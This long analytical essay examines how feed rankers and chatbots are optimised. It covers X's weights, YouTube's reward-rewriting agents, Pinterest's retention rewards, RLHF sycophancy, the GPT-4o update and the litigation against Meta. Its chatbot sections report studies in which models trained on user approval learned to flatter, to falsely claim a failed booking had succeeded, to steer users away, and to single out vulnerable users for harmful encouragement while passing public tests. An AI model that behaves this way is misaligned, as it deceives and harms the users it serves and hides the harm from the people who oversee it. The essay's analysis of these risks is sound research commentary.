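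The remedy was smaller than the "15x boost" Bier described. The August code adds 15 points to the usual 5 for a predicted reply, which quadruples its weight. The bonus applies only to original posts, and only when the viewer and the poster follow each other. X had decided to value conversations with friends more than those with strangers, as Facebook had when it set its multipliers in 2018. Engadget's reporter had not noticed the fall in ragebait that Bier described.

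Other rules, set by hand and not learned by the transformer, apply after the sum. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. When several posts by one author are being considered, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. The system can also lift a post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place in the feed. These rules may well improve the feed, and some of them limit how much engagement affects the ranking.

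The numbers have kept changing. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708. The penalty for "not interested" had gone from 43.2 in August to 47.52, 52.272, 53.07 and then 55.72, by his account. The first two increases are exactly 10% each, which looks more like a manual adjustment than an estimate from data.

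X has also written a new rule for posts that try to attract replies. A Grok model labels these posts, and according to X's description of the label, predicted replies then add nothing to a post's score. Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this rule was on. If it is, the rule uses a learned model to identify the posts but applies a penalty that people chose.

### YouTube's agents

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that Google built with its Gemini language models and has used to launch several changes to YouTube's recommender. The agents can rewrite the reward that the ranking model learns from, as well as the model's structure and training method.

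To design a reward, an agent searches logs of user behaviour for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get watched for longer. It then edits the reward formula, trains a model on the new version and checks how well the model's predictions match a sign of engagement such as long viewing. It can't choose a reward by lowest prediction error alone, because clicks are easier to predict than clicks and satisfaction together. A second agent selects the most promising candidates, tests them on real users and records the results for the next round.

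Wang, Wu and colleagues express the overall task as

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

Φ is the system's configuration, including its reward, and θ*(Φ) is the ranking model trained with it. M stands for YouTube's "north star business metrics", and Φ* is the configuration that maximises M within limits such as the cost of training. The agents can change Φ but not M. Their instructions list the metrics in order of importance and set guardrails, such as not letting another metric rise by more than 1%. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results.

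One agent added to the reward a factor for whether a user is actively engaging with content on the site. This raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for the part of the site being tested by 0.17%. Agents also found better values for four settings in the reward within two weeks, after engineers had spent several months failing to improve both metrics at once. On average, the agents' improvements to the YouTube-wide metric were larger than those from 64% of engineers' recent launches.

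The researchers describe the goal as users' long-term satisfaction, but they judge success by unnamed business metrics. Survey answers are among the hundred or so signals available for a reward, so an agent could give more weight to what users say. It would have a reason to do so only if that raised M or a measure that predicts M.

The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, while engineers manage ten at most. If M omits something users care about, the agents may therefore find ways to sacrifice it sooner than people would. Unlike the designers who worked by trial and error and kept few records, the agents explain every proposal in writing, so a reviewer can at least see why each change was supposed to help.

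### Pinterest's rewards for coming back

A better measure of success might bring the whole system closer to what users want. Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, has tried to look beyond the next click. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving Pins and following long trails of related ones tended to precede this change, but skimming many topics did not, once the researchers allowed for how many Pins each person had seen.

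Pinterest then added three rewards to the immediate actions it already predicted. The main one credits a Pin for what the user does later in the same session, discounted by γ as in an agent's return. Suppose a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.8. A Pin that leads to saves one and three steps later receives 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, even if the user never saves the Pin itself. Pinterest also penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost at once, and gives extra weight to Pins that draw users into topics unlike their earlier interests.

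Where the new rewards enter the ranking as predictions, the score is again a weighted sum. Software searches for the weights, and the team's aim is to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. Tests on the home feed gave these results:

| Added reward | Successful sessions | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later engagement (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% |
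| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A session counts as successful if the user does at least one thing from a list that includes saving, searching and opening a Pin. The reward for later engagement also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

Pinterest initially applied the penalty to any Pin that a user abandoned within a second. The overall results for the home feed improved, but these early averages hid harm to less regular users. Longer measurement showed that they were engaging less and that their retention was falling. For them, a look of between half a second and a second was often a sign of interest, so Pinterest lowered their threshold to half a second.

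Retention is probably closer to users' interests than clicks are. People are away from the feed when they decide whether to come back, and the revised penalty also led them to hide and report fewer Pins. But people can return out of habit, as the experiments on limiting phone use suggest. Retention also counts a user as a failure if they find the kitchen design they want on their first visit and never need Pinterest again.

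The case for rewarding longer sessions is weaker still. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues found that people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about two hours sooner than others, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Even if longer sessions did cause earlier returns, that would clearly benefit a company that sells advertising, but not necessarily the user. None of the measures of success they list comes from asking users, and the home feed tests lasted about a month, which is short for a claim about the long term.

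### The choice that remains

Pinterest's software and YouTube's agents can take over much of the work of choosing weights, and YouTube's agents can also choose which actions a reward includes. Both try alternatives and keep those that raise the launch measure. They cannot choose the launch measure itself this way, because they would need another measure to compare the candidates by. A company could have software look for the early measure that best predicts revenue in a year's time, but the company would then have chosen revenue as the standard. As a company automates more of the target, more depends on the few numbers its managers pick for judging the results.

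From X's published list of actions and weights, a user can see that a copied link earns 20 points, and can object, but can't see what result persuaded the company to choose that number. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, invited outsiders to submit code that "improves the algorithm". X will still need a measure of improvement to decide which submissions to accept.

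## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A feed selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Developers cannot score every possible answer in advance, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. The company does not have to write down what makes an answer good, but it still has to decide whose approval to seek and how to ask for it. Approval is also a flawed proxy for quality, because people like to hear that they are right. A chatbot trained on it may become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

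### From paired answers to a target

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it as two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

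The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for comparing things in pairs:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a one-point lead for A raises the chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula.

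Suppose someone asks whether to open a café serving soggy cereal, and raters compare a candid answer with one that flatters the person asking. If 60% of raters (an invented figure) choose the flattering answer, its score will end up about 0.41 higher, because the formula converts a lead of that size into a 60% chance of being chosen.

A chatbot trained only to raise its score can drift into odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the target becomes

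average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, which is zero if they are identical. The number β sets the price of drifting. Under this target, the best possible model follows a simple rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

If the starting model gives the flattering answer 20% of the time, the rule leads to these results:

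| β | How often the trained chatbot flatters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The raters were split 60 to 40, but with a weak enough penalty the chatbot flatters nearly everyone who asks. Training can turn a slight lean in people's judgements into a chatbot's standard behaviour. Gans (2026) analyses the training as a reweighting of this kind in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. He finds that it improves the answers if the reward matches their true quality, but can amplify the error if it doesn't.

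The formula also gives the flattering answer the same lead, 0.41, whether everyone slightly prefers it or 60% of people love it and the other 40% can't stand it. The chatbot learns to flatter in both cases.

### Choices that come before the training

A company must decide whether to hire crowdworkers to rate the answers, pay professionals or use its customers' reactions. It also writes the raters' instructions, and raters told to check facts may choose differently from those told to pick the answer they would rather receive. Early researchers described the method as neutral between ethical views because it would work with anyone's preferences. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the organisation building the product is therefore responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

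Chatbots are usually trained on a combination of several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. It adds that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. These weights work like those in a ranking formula, but OpenAI does not give their values.

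Outsiders seldom see the reward model either. Companies and independent testers examine finished chatbots closely, but, according to Lambert and colleagues, developers have historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why users' reactions are attractive for training: they are free, they arrive continuously, and pleasing users is good for business. But they bring a danger that paid ratings mostly avoid. When a user has just described their life, the chatbot knows a good deal about them and can learn what pleases that kind of person. It usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average.

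### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy began with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. By OpenAI's account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release.

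In a second, more specific account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and that three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.15 points. The flattering answer comes out ahead, by 0.05 points, only when all three changes are combined, so a team that tests them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

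Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test that could decide a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

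The company said it would treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as possible grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

According to Fortune, the journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that the A/B test had misled OpenAI because flattery wins individual comparisons but becomes annoying when it is constant. If she is right, more comparisons would not have helped. Testers would have needed to use the model for longer before giving their opinion.

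### Usage and the decision to launch

OpenAI's explanation makes the episode look like a specification error, in which a useful signal got too much weight. Later reporting adds a commercial measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important yardstick by April 2025. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI launched, known internally as HH.

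OpenAI says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns" among other things, but in explaining the launch it mentions only that people liked the model. It also says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the company overruled people who had correctly identified the fault.

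The rollback did not end the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored March version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI described its aims as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company also looks at how many people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Zuckerberg made the same assumption about Facebook. In both cases, return visits are weak evidence of usefulness, because people return to an adviser who always takes their side as well as to one who is usually right.

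The link between heavy use and benefit is uncertain at best. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab stresses that these findings are correlations, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Even so, a rise in daily use is weak evidence that an update has done users good.

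In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. But some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback of the kind blamed for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Training on them had greatly increased the number of daily users, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits.

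According to longer extracts from that report, posted on ziyunli's personal website, ChatGPT had shown users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on tests of science or reasoning. Some employees had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

An innocent error explains the first launch reasonably well, since OpenAI gained nothing from being ridiculed and reversed course within days. It explains the company's later decisions less well. By October, OpenAI knew that users' approval could favour flattery, but it still set a goal for daily use and returned to the same kind of data. It had examined this incentive and decided that its safeguards against the risk were good enough, a judgement that outsiders had little means of checking.

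### Learning whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' reactions alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations with the retrained chatbot, and repeated the process.

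Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to respond badly to being told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user really wanted to go. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded encouragement, so the chatbot learned to give it.

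Most people would not reward a chatbot for recommending drugs, so the researchers also made the susceptible users a minority. When only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Training on approval can lead a chatbot to treat users differently because doing so earns more approval. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and the other two only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals and giving everyone encouragement earns two, but a chatbot that tells the users apart earns all 100. Training can produce this behaviour even though it adds only two approvals. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, and 2% of them would be 16 million people.

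The attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to switch from lying to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the training, and no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

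The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, one of which they call unrealistic. They often described the susceptible users as gullible in the background information, although the result held when they did not. The study therefore can't establish how common such behaviour is in commercial chatbots, but it does show that the average user's experience, which is what an A/B test measures, can look fine while a few people are treated badly. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which training on feedback from human raters led models to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions.

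### Training to win

Businesses may also train models to win customers or votes rather than thumbs-up ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between competing versions, and the researchers trained the models on the winners.

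They then measured how often each trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% would mean no improvement, and used another model to look for harmful content. With the training method that also used the audience's comments, the results were these:

| Task | Model | Win rate | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
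| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its gain did not depend on the simulated audience.

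The study's headline figures sound more alarming than this table. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with increases in harm from Qwen under a different training method. The results also don't support a fixed trade-off between honesty and success. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts won more attention with less disinformation.

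The safer conclusion is that rewarding a model only for winning does nothing to keep it accurate, so accuracy can slip whenever a false detail helps it win or makes no difference. El and Zou add that the harm usually falls on the public, and that the organisation using the model pays only if a court finds it liable.

### Why approval rewards flattery

The experiments on people's own disputes connect sycophancy most directly to the ratings that companies collect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done about 50% more than people did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases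 on average.

When statements described harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that either endorsed it or objected to it. Many answers did neither, so the share of all answers that endorsed the act was lower.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the readers who had blamed the writer. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was either about as flattering as commercial models or much less so. On scales from 1 to 7, the flattering version had these effects compared with the other:

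| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | About 2 points higher | About 1 point higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | About 1.4 points lower | About 0.5 points lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The effects varied little with personality or attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to unusually vulnerable people. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be why its users felt less need to apologise.

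The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. They also asked for real conflicts in which the fault was unclear and heard only one side, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. But whoever was right, people gave higher marks to the chatbot that agreed with them, and a reward model fitted to such marks will learn to score agreement higher.

This finding complicates a remedy that looks promising for feeds, which is to ask people what they want when their behaviour is a poor guide. When asked in this study, people praised the answers that made them less willing to repair a friendship. Users might answer differently a month later, once they know how the quarrel ended. But a later survey would still omit the view of the friend, who never used the chatbot and didn't get an apology.

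### What companies promise and what others can check

The two companies whose chatbots appear most often in this debate have both published rules against sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it before the April 2025 update, which shows that a written rule has little effect if no reward or launch test enforces it.

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had delayed OpenAI's advertising plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. In January 2026, the company announced that it would test advertisements. It said that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimise for time spent.

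Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbots, published a constitution for them the same month. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friendship is good for them. It also asks Claude to take account of legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that Claude is central to its commercial success.

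Outsiders can test some of this by asking a chatbot the questions that Cheng and colleagues used and counting how often it takes the user's side. They could also compare the answers that people get with and without advertisements. The results can soon be out of date, because a company can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year. Such tests may also miss harm to a minority of users, as the public tests did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Those researchers think that detecting this harm requires checking a model on the kind of conversations it was trained on, which usually only the developer can do.

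The training is even harder to check. A company could truthfully say that it does not optimise for time spent while launching whichever version brings people back on more days. It could also keep every answer free of advertisers' influence and still favour versions that lead to longer conversations, which leave more room for advertisements. To rule this out, somebody would need to see the reward signals, their weights and the results that decided each launch. X has published at least the weights for its feed.

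### Subscriptions, advertisements and thumbs

The resemblance to social media is strongest where companies use the same launch measures, such as daily users. The sources of revenue differ, and they reward different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs a company 1 cent to answer and that advertisements bring in an average of 2 cents a message. A subscription costs $20 a month. The company is choosing between two versions of its chatbot:

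| | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per user each month | 100 | 300 |
| Answers with a thumbs up, among those rated | 50% | 60% |
| Monthly profit from a free user who sees advertisements | $1 | $3 |
| Expected monthly profit from a subscriber, if 80% renew | $15 | $13 |

The flattering version does better on both advertising revenue and thumbs-up ratings. The candid version is more profitable under a subscription, because long conversations cost the company money and bring in nothing extra. Flattery could also make people more likely to renew, though, and in this example the flattering version becomes more profitable once its renewal rate passes 90%.

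GPT-4o's later history suggests that attachment can have this effect. OpenAI tried to withdraw the model in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that the company restored access for paying subscribers. It retired the model in February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, a Greek newspaper. OpenAI's public reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision said the company had also found the model's harmful effects hard to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of them to keep the model, and one user credited it with talking him out of suicide.

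Those users were paying for the model and had chosen it from a menu, so their preference was more deliberate than a click in a feed. Some may well have been better off with it. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm "they really didn't want". OpenAI had a reason to listen to the first group because they paid for subscriptions, but it also had a reason to stop because of the harm to the second group, which has also led to lawsuits.

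A company may also have more commercial reason to make a chatbot accurate than to make a feed accurate. Someone who uses a chatbot to write software will notice when the code fails, even if the chatbot praised their plan. Users have no such test for advice about a marriage or a business idea, and To Vima reports that researchers still find some sycophancy in all chatbots. A company's wish to keep its customers therefore protects them best when they can check the answers themselves.

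The companies hold most of the evidence on what users can't check. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

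## Attempts to change targets through courts, law and disclosure

Outsiders learned much of what they know about companies' targets from lawsuits. In 2026, American courts and state governments also used lawsuits to change the services, mainly by limiting how long teenagers can use them, but changed little about how posts are ranked. European law can affect ranking more directly. So could two proposals from researchers, to make companies document their targets and to base the targets partly on surveys.

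### Two juries and a judge

In March 2026, two juries found against Meta within two days. The jury in Los Angeles, where Zuckerberg had testified, found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their products in ways that contributed to a girl's mental health problems. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) puts the damages at $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

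Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Some lawsuits have got around it by objecting to the platforms' own designs, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In principle a ranking target is also a design choice, so the same argument could apply to it.

However, damages don't oblige a company to change anything, and they affect its targets only if it expects to keep paying. Meta can easily afford $4.2 million, but a thousand defeats of that size would cost it $4.2 billion, and thousands of similar claims are pending. Even then, Meta could choose to change the ranking, change something cheaper or keep paying. Companies can also settle before a jury decides. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal case brought by a school district, and the next is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a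 group that campaigns against large technology companies.

The other jury, in New Mexico, imposed $375 million in penalties after finding that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. The state then asked a judge to treat the platforms as a public nuisance. Governments have used this doctrine against contaminated water and lead paint, and it allows a judge to order a company to remove the harmful condition. Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days* reports that the state's attorney general planned to ask for changes to the algorithm, age checks and an independent monitor.

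On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, comparing its platforms to factories and the harm to children to their pollution. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) lists a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. The measures run for five years, according to *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The limit on hours restricts how long minors can use the platforms without changing what the platforms are optimised for. Meta said it would appeal, and the order set no deadline for introducing the measures.

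### The settlement of 26 August

A larger case began in Oakland, California, on 18 August, when four states took Meta to trial on behalf of many others. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Eight days later, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. It took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

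The settlement guarantees the states about $12 billion over ten years and could bring them up to $17.1 billion, though Meta gives the maximum as about $18 billion. Rossini puts $17 billion at roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the period. The guaranteed sum resembles the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because it stays the same whether Meta's feeds get better or worse.

The terms for users under 18 are more likely to affect the feeds. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and press accounts describe these as the main ones:

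| Term | Direct effect on ranking |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent agrees to more | None |
| No access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | None |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use | None |
| Hidden counts of likes and reactions | None, though people may react differently |
| Autoplay that teenagers or parents can turn off | None |
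| A non-personalised feed that teenagers can choose or parents can require | Replaces the usual ranking for those who use it |
| An independent auditor for five years | None, but the auditor can examine internal data |

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Both measures expire after five years unless Meta's rivals accept similar ones.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, complains in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the system behind the harm "remains substantially intact". The settlement's terms support this, because they do not stop Meta from ranking a teenager's feed by predicted engagement for two hours a day.

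But a time limit can change which rankings are worth building. Suppose three teenagers use Instagram for one, two and four hours a day, and engineers find a ranking change that would increase everyone's use by a quarter.

| Teenager | No limit, before and after the change | Two-hour limit, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Light user | 1 → 1.25 hours | 1 → 1.25 hours |
| Medium user | 2 → 2.5 hours | 2 → 2 hours |
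| Heavy user | 4 → 5 hours | 2 → 2 hours |
| Total | 7 → 8.75 hours | 5 → 5.25 hours |

The change adds 1.75 hours a day without the limit, but with the limit it adds only 0.25, all from the light user. The limit would give a company that chose which changes to launch by total time much less reason to make the feed harder for heavy users to leave, even though no court had altered its formula.

The effect is only partial. Meta would still gain by getting light users to spend up to two hours, and it could try to earn more from each permitted minute. It might also develop its rankings for adults, who have no time limit, and then use them for teenagers. The effect also depends on parents leaving the limit in place and on Meta recognising teenagers who have several accounts or claim to be older.

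### The optional feed and the auditor

The non-personalised feed is the only settlement term that replaces the target, and it does so only for people who choose it. Meta must remind teenagers about it four times a year, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*. Meta's internal data showed that adoption of some of its safety tools was under 2% among young users, and that parents used its tools to supervise fewer than 1% of young users' accounts in the United States. If similarly few teenagers choose the feed, engagement ranking will still determine which posts nearly all of them see.

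Making the feed the default would bring it to far more people, but it might not help them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute itself points out that the same kind of feed has been available in the European Union for years, with no measurable evidence that young people are more satisfied or better off. The American experiments with chronological feeds also found little benefit. A more serious criticism of the settlement is that it lets teenagers choose between ranking for engagement and date order, but doesn't require Meta to develop a ranking that serves them better.

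EPIC proposes a different default, under which a platform could personalise feeds using only preferences that users have expressly stated. Adults could opt in to rankings based on their behaviour. This would affect the target by restricting its inputs, since a company can't rank posts by predicted viewing time if it may not use records of viewing.

The auditor could learn more than any outsider has so far. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to staff, raw data and internal communications, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to fix it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The public will see only non-confidential summaries.

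The auditor will check whether Meta does what it promised, so Meta could pass every audit even if its feed left teenagers miserable for two hours a day. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants companies to have "effectiveness obligations", with independent measurement of the harm young people experience. The auditor will set or approve the measures for judging compliance, so it may be able to do some of this if those measures cover what happens to teenagers as well as which features Meta has installed.

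The settlement also left the public with less evidence because, as Rossini notes, a full trial would have put more of Meta's research on young users into the record. Meta has agreed to set up an independent research foundation, which could partly make up for this if its researchers get the data they need.

### Payments that depend on rivals

About $5 billion of the settlement depends on what Meta's competitors do. According to Meta, YouTube and TikTok must each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and make a matching payment to the states. Bansal and Hendrix add that Snap must accept equivalent duties. The companies could take on these duties through a settlement, a new law or verified voluntary compliance. Meta would then pay the states more and cut its own limit for teenagers from two hours to one.

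Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app open another. It has an obvious interest in saying so because, as Rossini observes, if the limits make its apps less profitable, similar limits would cost its rivals money too. But the payments give the argument some weight. Meta agreed to pay the extra $5 billion, about $500 million a year over ten years, only if its rivals faced the same restrictions. It presumably expects to lose a good deal of business if they don't. The sum was negotiated, so it is not an estimate of that loss.

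If Meta is right, competition is part of the cause of harmful targets. A manager who wanted teenagers to spend less time on Instagram might just see them spend it on TikTok, with no benefit to the teenagers and a loss to Meta. This seems to contradict Cooper and Arnao, who blame harmful feeds on too little competition. Both can be true if companies compete hard for people's time but barely compete on whether people are glad to have spent it. In that case, more rivals of the same kind would make feeds more harmful, but a rival that earned money from satisfied users might improve them.

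Under the settlement, a new rival app could undo the finding that the industry has adopted the rules if, for four months in a row, it has at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it.

The clause also gives the states an incentive, which Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors. Keller could find no precedent for the clause. About a month later, TikTok settled on a similar basis with Alabama, which receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. Keller considers TikTok's promises to teenagers weak compared with Meta's.

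The attorneys general now have a measurable goal, because they earn the extra payments by getting other companies to accept time limits, night blocks and age checks. They would earn nothing more for changing how those companies rank posts. Another clause makes it harder for any one state to ask Meta for such a change, because if Meta agrees to stricter terms with one participating state, it must offer them to all the others within 30 days.

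Three states remain outside the main agreement. Texas settled separately for $1 billion. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts". New Mexico has since won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a data privacy case, according to Keller.

### Doubts about addiction and fears for speech

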